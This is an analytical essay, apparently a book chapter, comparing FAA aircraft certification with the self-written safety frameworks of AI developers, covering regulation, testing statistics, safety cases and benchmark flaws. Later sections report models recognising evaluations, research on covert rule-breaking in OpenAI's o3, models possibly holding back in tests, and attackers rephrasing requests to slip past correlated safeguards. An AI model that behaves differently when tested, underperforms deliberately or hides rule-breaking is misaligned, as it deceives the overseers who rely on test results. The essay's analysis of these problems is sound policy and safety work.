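When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, nearly every rule the aircraft would have to meet was already public. The FAA had written the rules, they had the force of law, and Boeing could not change them without a public procedure. For many of them, the FAA had also published a method of showing compliance that it would accept. These features make a standard settled. Engineers at Boeing and the FAA could still disagree about the aircraft, but they worked from the same written rules.

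AI developers publish their thresholds too. They also write them, interpret them and change them.

### How a certification basis comes together

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs type certification. An application for a new airliner stays valid for five years. A manufacturer that takes longer has to apply again or accept later versions of the rules, so it cannot keep old requirements by applying early and working slowly.

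A changed design such as the MAX must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. But the manufacturer can follow older rules for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting a newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. For example, the FAA accepted that the MAX did not need the kind of crew-alerting system that current rules require for new designs.

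Some Part 25 rules are as vague as the thresholds AI companies have published. The rule behind the dispute over the MAX's rudder cable requires a manufacturer to "minimize" the hazards when an engine breaks apart. FAA guidance gives the manufacturer a specific way to comply. It assumes that a third of an engine disc flies off, takes all practical precautions, and then shows that such a fragment has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe. The manufacturer can propose another method, but it has to persuade the FAA that the method is good enough.

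The rules change slowly. A working group recommended a revision of paragraph 25.1309, the rule on system failures, in 2002, and the FAA adopted a revision in 2024. Manufacturers sit on such groups and help write the industry standards that the FAA accepts for software, so they have a hand in the rules they must meet. However, Boeing shares those committees with its competitors, and the FAA decides which rules to adopt and which standards to accept.

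Boeing's request for relief from a rule for the MAX 7 shows how public the process is. If pilots left the engine anti-ice system on in dry air, part of the engine inlet could overheat and break up. Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption so that it could certify the aircraft first and fix the inlet later. Pilots' unions and a senator objected, and Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024.

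Boeing had more success with Congress. A law passed after the crashes barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed the deadline, and Congress lifted the ban for them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. This is about as close as a manufacturer gets to changing its own standard, and it required a majority in both houses.

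### Rules for features nobody foresaw

Under Part 21, a special condition for a novel feature must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then adds the final text to that aircraft's certification basis, where it binds the manufacturer like any other rule.

The Boeing 787 needed a special condition for its large lithium-ion batteries, because the existing battery rules were written when aircraft used older chemistries. The FAA's 2007 special condition required, among other things, that the design prevent uncontrolled rises in temperature and stop dangerous gases from building up. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries overheated within nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, which is at least 200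 times the predicted rate. The FAA grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

A special condition can be sensible even when the evidence of compliance is badly wrong. But Boeing's commitment was known, which made the failure easy to recognise. The special-condition procedure also depends on someone noticing that a feature is novel, and the FAA's engineers did not recognise that MCAS was.

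### Three thresholds for the same danger

Most developers have a threshold for models that could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for weapons that already exist and another for new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 define roughly the same danger in their own terms.

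| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon, and use it | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
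| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios |
| Who approves a change | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's leadership | Google |

Suppose a model guides a chemistry graduate through a known recipe far better than anything available in 2021, but only slightly better than a model anyone can already download. It probably crosses OpenAI's threshold. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's definition depends on the scenario, and whether it meets Anthropic's depends on whether "significantly" means compared with a search engine or with the downloadable model. Anthropic names the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons, so it could presumably have named a baseline here too.

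None of the three attaches a number to the amount of help. That isn't a serious flaw in itself, since Part 25 also sets no number when it says "minimize". But unlike with Part 25, no outside body has published a method for deciding what counts as significant, and the company resolves any doubt about its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

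Anthropic's rules for amendment are the most elaborate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of changes by the day it takes effect. This requirement is a real constraint, and it lets outsiders trace the changes described below. But nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree to a change, and there is no public comment period.

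The companies also choose which dangers their thresholds cover. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current policy has none, although Amodei wants Congress to require testing for cyberattacks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named cyber operations as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the February 2026 version removed these references without explanation. They guess that Anthropic had come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

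### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic described its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy divided safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached a threshold required the next level. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contains no such general promise. The older edition had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling. The nearest counterpart to that section in the new version is an appendix about competitors.

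Under the current version of that appendix, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk. In other cases it can pause but has not promised to. It keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, have become recommendations for the whole industry.

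Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in an accompanying post. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. In the policy itself, it adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

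People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an exception in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. On this reading, the promise was always conditional. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the policy clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition directly if it had meant one. Both are more or less right about the text, but on either reading, a promise with its main exception in a footnote is a poor substitute for a rule.

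Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a pledge it would probably have broken, and they value the new risk reports, which must cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They also repeat one of Anthropic's better arguments, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Boeing had the same kind of incentive when the severity class of a failure determined how much equipment it had to add, but it could not respond by abolishing the class.

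The timing of other changes is harder to defend than the main change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold. Anthropic revised the definition of the remaining threshold in April and again in July, and says that it has been difficult to define precisely. The July version is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

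In an earlier case, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill, and first applied the standard to a model later that month. It argued that the dangers did not justify guarding against such people, which may well be correct. In aviation, a manufacturer that wanted a narrower rule just before certification would have had to argue for it to the FAA.

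A developer can also make its standard stricter. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standard it must meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence of good faith and probably cost Anthropic a good deal, but the people who made the decision were free to decide the opposite.

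### What the law adds

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and how it sets its thresholds. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk for a model, so a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

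Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance document is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the promises California can enforce are weaker than the ones people quote.

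New York came closer to setting a level of safety. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit is vague but substantive, and courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. From January 2027, the amended act will require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

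The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them or order them to withdraw a model from the market. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Providers that sign it must define risk tiers, state what level of risk they accept, and hold back any model that exceeds that level. Providers that do not sign must show compliance some other way.

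The code therefore serves a similar purpose to the FAA's guidance on engine fragments, except that the FAA provides a figure, while companies supply their own under the code. The Commission can object to a company's choice, which American regulators cannot do under these state laws. If the Commission objects often enough and publishes its reasons, a common level might emerge from its decisions. At present, companies are bound only to have a limit and keep to it.

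California has since begun to address who writes standards. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 (Chapter 179, Statutes of 2026) on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to set criteria for designating expert AI auditors by January 2028, and to convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

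SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire an auditor or undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. An earlier draft would have given developers of certified models a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. In the enacted version, an audit against an identified standard is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators were right to be cautious, since the standards do not exist yet. The law's working groups may be its most useful part, because committees of competitors also produced aviation's technical standards.

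### Aviation before it had standards

Aviation also had no standards at first, and certification began before a complete set existed. In the early 1920s, before any federal law on the subject, American aircraft insurers turned to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods and other products for fire hazards. It began a voluntary scheme to register aircraft and certify their airworthiness.

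Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the Department of Commerce issued the first American type certificate in March 1927, for the Buhl Airster, a small biplane. On one view, a regulator that waits for a mature science of AI safety is waiting for a level of knowledge that the first aircraft inspectors did not have about aircraft.

The history supports starting early, but the first inspectors knew more than the comparison suggests. By 1926, people had been flying powered aircraft for over twenty years and had fought a world war with them. The early requirements dealt heavily with structural strength, with which the army and navy had years of experience. Engineers could turn a wing upside down, pile sandbags on it and see what load broke it. They knew roughly what loads a wing met in flight, so they could judge from the test whether it was likely to break in the air.

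Accidents then led to more rules. In March 1931 a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. Moisture had probably weakened the glue inside the wooden wing, where inspectors could not easily see the damage. The government grounded aircraft of that type and demanded inspections. Much later, regulators used the accident record to choose the failure rates now in the guidance on paragraph 25.1309.

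AI has a few subjects on which a regulator could begin in the same way, and security is probably the best of them. The research organisation RAND has graded the protection of models by the kind of attacker it could resist, and Anthropic refers to those grades in its recommendations. An inspector can also test a developer's security by attacking its network. For biological weapons, by contrast, the equivalent of an accident record would be a record of attacks, and the laboratory trials that might replace it have been slow and inconclusive.

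Even the FAA's special conditions for novel designs depend on existing standards. The 787's battery was new, but the FAA could require it to be as safe as the rest of the aircraft because Part 25 already described that level of safety. A special condition for an AI model would have no such standard to match. An AI regulator could still write a first rule, as the Department of Commerce did for aircraft, but it would have to choose the level of safety itself and defend that choice with much less experience than the FAA has.

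### Neural networks on board aircraft

Aviation regulators, who already have to approve AI in aircraft, might seem the best prepared for it. Conventional aviation software usually follows DO-178C, a standard the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and, for the most critical software, run tests that exercise every part of that code. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified this way.

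That record is impressive, but it covers less than it seems to. MCAS behaved as specified, but its requirements were dangerous. DO-178C helps engineers establish that software meets its requirements, and leaves others to make sure those requirements are right.

A neural network makes even the first part difficult. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and an engineer cannot point to the numbers that implement a particular requirement. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) concludes that standards like DO-178C are not adaptable enough for such systems. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, in-flight monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system each covered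 only part of the problem.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, whose training has finished, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. The FAA proposes to begin with learned systems in uses where a failure would do little harm, and to extend existing methods as experience accumulates. Learning systems would need a different approach because they could change after an inspector had approved them.

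The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has worked out more of the detail. It set up an AI task force in October 2018, according to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025). The review also found that standards bodies had concentrated on less critical uses, such as route planning and predictive maintenance. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

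Under EASA's guidance, an applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will operate. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, these might include distance, angle of approach, light and weather. The applicant must then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the network performs well enough across them, and that the crew can understand and override it. EASA assumes that the applicant freezes the network before approval.

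ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, chooses its manoeuvres from a table of about two gigabytes, which is inconveniently large for avionics. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table in a few megabytes. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed adding a "safety net", in which engineers check in advance where the networks might give different advice from the table, and the aircraft uses a stored extract of the table in those regions.

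All of this works because the network performs one task. Engineers can describe every situation it will face with a handful of measurements, and they have a correct answer to compare with its output in each one. They also know what the aircraft will do with the output, so they can assign a severity class to a mistake. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the conditions of use, because users can type anything and connect the model to almost any software. The developer also has no table of correct answers to store alongside the model, and the same answer about a toxin may help a doctor or a poisoner.

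A company could still use EASA's method for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model, such as a tool that only sorts maintenance reports. The approval would cover that use, with its own data, limits and human checks, but would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

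## What tests and analysis can prove

Boeing had flown the 737 MAX 10 for nearly 1,000 hours before the FAA's pilots joined the flight tests. If there were no dangerous failures in those hours, the flights alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less often than about once in 330 hours. The target for catastrophic failures is no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers use analysis to cover the gap, which is a factor of about three million.

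AI developers can test a model many more times than anyone can fly an aircraft, but they have much less analysis to add to the results.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent and works back through the failures that could cause it. Engineers add the failures' probabilities if any one of them would be enough to cause the event, and multiply them if the failures have to happen together and are independent.

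Take a system that can push an aircraft's nose down by mistake, and assume for now that the pilots could not recover. Each of its two sensors gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. The computer also sends a false command, through an electrical fault of its own, once in 2 billion hours. These are illustrative figures. If the computer acts only when both sensors agree, the total is:

(10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵) + (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

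The pair of sensors has a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. Nobody could measure a rate that low, but airlines' repair records can provide the rate for a single sensor. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with two sensors and each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 60 sensor failures a year.

Multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose one sensor failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. That adds 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ to the probability that both fail, and the system now misses the target by a factor of ten, although each sensor is as reliable as before. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on paragraph 25.1309, treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

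Hidden faults also invalidate the calculation. If nobody checks a sensor for 100 hours, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has already failed. If it has, a single failure of the other sensor leaves none working. The combined rate is again about 10⁻⁸. Getting back to 10⁻⁹ would require checking the sensor about every ten hours.

With one sensor instead of two, there is no second failure rate to multiply by, so the rate stays at 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic failure. MCAS used only one sensor, and it passed because Boeing assumed that the pilots would recover when it classified the severity of failures.

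The same rate just meets the target for a major failure. For a hazardous failure in an extreme manoeuvre, engineers can also multiply the rate by the small share of time that an airliner spends in such manoeuvres. The arithmetic can therefore be correct for the classes Boeing chose, even though the assumption about the pilots was wrong.

In principle, a fault tree could include the pilots as another component. The single-sensor system would cause a crash at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour if crews failed to recover once in 10,000 times, and 10⁻⁶ per hour if they failed once in ten. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. It lets engineers assume that pilots respond correctly, provided that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, so the calculation can treat a doubtful response as certain.

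The 2024 guidance, which follows a law Congress passed after the crashes, does more to test that assumption. It calls for manufacturers to document pilots' response times and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. It also warns against relying on pilots in place of good design.

### Software without a failure rate

Software does not wear out, so a mistake in a program is there from the first day on every aircraft that carries it. New software also has no repair records from which to estimate a failure rate. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test a complex system exhaustively, so it allows them to rely instead on development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system. This effort must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

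For software, DO-178C turns this effort into a list of objectives. Programs whose failure could be catastrophic have to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the item's developer has to verify about 30 of those. Programs that could cause only minor failures have to meet 26. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a manufacturer should satisfy every objective for its software's level and produce the records to show it. But none of the objectives is a failure rate because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods of prediction "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

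Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, objected that regulators demanded a tiny probability of failure, admitted that nobody could prove it, and then certified the software by some other, insufficient method. A good record with the same method on earlier projects gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no prior reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure next time is still 1 in 12.

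Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the industry had still gathered little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices worked. They also noted with some irritation that defenders of the existing system were citing their argument to support it, reasoning that if nobody can prove the number, it must be right not to ask for it.

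Their criticism is right about what can be proved before the first flight. Still, software certified this way has an excellent safety record, and a later FAA report spells out the argument for trusting it, which DO-178C only implies. Much of the confidence in this software comes from decades of service by programs with narrow tasks, and new AI models have no such record.

### Three divided by the number of tests

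Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone that it happens less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

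Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did a related calculation in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

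The same formula applies to AI. If a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model and finds no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day, and the tests cannot distinguish that number from zero.

AI developers can reduce this problem because they can run tests quickly. Butler and Finelli noted that very high reliability becomes measurable if a system receives inputs slowly in service but engineers can test it quickly. In their example, a system that handles one input a month would need 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. They did not expect this to help with flight controls, which handle at least ten inputs a second in normal use.

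Repeated testing does help with language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If 10,000 copies each complete a test in a minute, three million tests take five hours. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to one in a million uses. The developer can repeat the tests on the next model, keep every transcript, and finish before any customer has access. For ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer to a common question about drug doses, these tests give much more direct evidence than an aircraft maker could get from test flights.

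Littlewood and Strigini observed that once faster computers made extensive testing practical, the main doubts shifted to the test equipment and the method of judging the results. Nobody can read three million transcripts, so AI developers often use another model to grade them. If that grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one type of failure, clean runs are no evidence that such failures are rare, however many runs there are.

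### Why a large model has no fault tree

An airline can count a sensor's failures, but the numbers inside a large model have no failure rates and cannot be matched to requirements.

An AI model's safeguards are its closest equivalent to an aircraft's separate components. A developer might train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, add a filter that screens requests, and add another that screens answers. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100 when tested separately, and they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three.

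But a request that gets past the model's training is probably well disguised, and the disguise may also get it past the filters. If each filter misses half of the requests that reach it, the combined failure rate is 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400. The filters are still worth having, but they reduce failures by a factor of four, rather than the factor of 10,000 we would expect if failures were independent.

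Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. The problem is usually worse with AI, since a million users may be talking to copies of one model. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so if the developer uses a second copy as a checker, it may well miss the first copy's mistakes.

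People may also want the model to fail. In its guidance, the FAA asks engineers to consider outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but it excludes sabotage from its definition. Manufacturers deal with security under separate standards. Unlike a gust or a bird, someone who wants help with a weapon can search for a weakness by trying hundreds of phrasings, then share the one that works. The failure rate for that request can then rise from almost zero to almost one without any change to the model.

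The 3/n bound therefore applies only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Developers hire people to attack their models, which is a good way to find weaknesses. If 40 skilled attackers fail after a month, the developer has learned something about how much effort an attack takes, but not how often the model will fail against the attackers it faces after release.

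### Faulty questions and recognised tests

Even a large test is useful only if its questions are sound. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that the automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data.

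Faulty checks make a model look weaker than it is, while earlier exposure makes it look stronger. A company choosing a programming assistant might worry most about inflated scores, but a developer that wants to show a model is too weak to be dangerous has more reason to worry about faulty checks, because they could falsely reassure it.

The research organisation FutureHouse found a similar problem in July 2025 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later commissioned a review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even if the lower figure is right, a scientist who made no mistakes would probably score only a little over 80% on these questions, so a model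 whose scores levelled off there might have reached the limit of the test rather than of its own knowledge.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without statistical tests, a reader cannot easily tell whether a difference between two scores is more than chance.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct than a wrong answer key. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached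 92%.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one set of automated behaviour tests included remarks that it might be being tested. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published results on a training method meant to reduce hidden rule-breaking. The rate of hidden rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the trained model's outputs also referred more often to being tested, so the researchers could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

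By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was affecting what an outside tester would conclude. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of an early version, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment (whether it would pursue the goals its developer intended) without substantial further work.

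This evidence weakens the assumption behind the 3/n bound that behaviour in the tests is a fair sample of behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that models behave worse in real use. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could find it in the code. But a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a developer may have no equivalent code to look for.

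### Safety cases

If tests alone cannot justify a release, a developer could set out its whole argument in a safety case and let others look for the weak point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

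A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model, in this product, will not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that safeguards would stop anyone from extracting that knowledge, or that the model can be trusted not to provide it. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The second depends on whether the safeguards would fail together, and the third depends heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

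In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case can merely record what everyone involved already believes, particularly if its author wants the system to be found safe.

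OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are the kind that a safety case is meant to justify. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards, and that it was also rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

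OpenAI's 2025 framework already included something close to a safety case, a Safeguards Report on whether its protections reduce a risk enough, but OpenAI judges the report itself. To serve the same purpose as a finding of compliance, a safety case would need a claim precise enough for an outsider to reject and a level of acceptable risk that the developer had not chosen. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes the first point about software in general, arguing that no system is dependable in every respect, so a claim has to be explicit to be useful. A safety case could also list the assumptions on which it depends and lapse when they no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to do.

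The assumptions also limit how much safety the argument can establish. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to allow for them, which is to count the system as failing whenever an assumption is false:

probability of failure ≤ probability that an assumption is false + probability of failure if all the assumptions are true

Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe if it did not hold back in the tests. If reviewers think there is a 5% chance that it did hold back, the argument can only show that the overall risk is at most 5.01%. This bound is probably too high, since a model that held back might still be harmless. But running another million tests of the same kind would barely change it. The developer would need better evidence that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested, just as Boeing needed better evidence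 about pilots' reactions rather than a more precise failure rate for the sensor.

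## Fixed designs, changing models and use before release

Before an official test, an aircraft manufacturer must confirm that the test aircraft matches the design it wants the FAA to approve, or list any differences. If the aircraft passes, the result also holds for later aircraft built to the same drawings. AI developers have no exact equivalent of these drawings, and they change their products far more often than aircraft manufacturers do.

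### What a type certificate covers

A type certificate covers the type design, which Part 21 defines as the drawings and specifications that describe the aircraft, the materials and manufacturing processes that determine its strength, the limits and inspections that keep it airworthy, and any other data needed to compare later aircraft with the approved one. The type design includes software, so the version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees was part of the MAX's approved design, whether or not the FAA's engineers understood it.

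Engines have their own type certificates, and the aircraft manufacturer must then show that the engine is safe as installed. Outsiders also need approval to alter a design. For example, a company that sells satellite aerials for airlines to fit to their 737s normally needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must show that the altered aircraft still meets airworthiness requirements.

Part 21 classifies a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer can handle minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted in advance, without first submitting evidence for each one. For a major change, it has to submit the evidence and show compliance again.

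The FAA must also decide which edition of the rules applies. If it finds a change "significant", the current rules apply, with some exceptions; otherwise, the manufacturer can usually keep to older rules. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to split one large change into several small ones. If a change is so extensive that almost everything needs investigating again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

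### How the MAX benefited from earlier 737s

The MAX was a changed version of a 1967 design. Current rules applied by default, but Boeing obtained exceptions, including one for crew alerting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this kind of review focused too much on individual changes. It recommended that regulators assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft and set criteria for when a design is too old to support modern safety requirements.

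MCAS was new and still had to comply, so those exceptions do not explain it. The MAX's link to earlier 737s mattered more for pilot training. A pilot qualified on an earlier 737 did not need a new licence rating for the MAX, only training in the differences. Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep those differences small. According to the House committee, Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

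In June 2017 Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Boeing employees talked the airline out of it. Messages that Boeing released in January 2020 show one of them mocking the request. Lion Air flight 610 crashed sixteen months after that exchange. Simulator training might not have prevented the crash, because simulators then did not reproduce an MCAS failure properly. Even so, the FAA required simulator training before the MAX returned to service.

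Lighter review of a derivative aircraft works only if the list of differences from the original is complete. Boeing compiled much of that list and had played down MCAS, so pilots received no training on MCAS, the most important difference.

### Finding the equivalent of a type design

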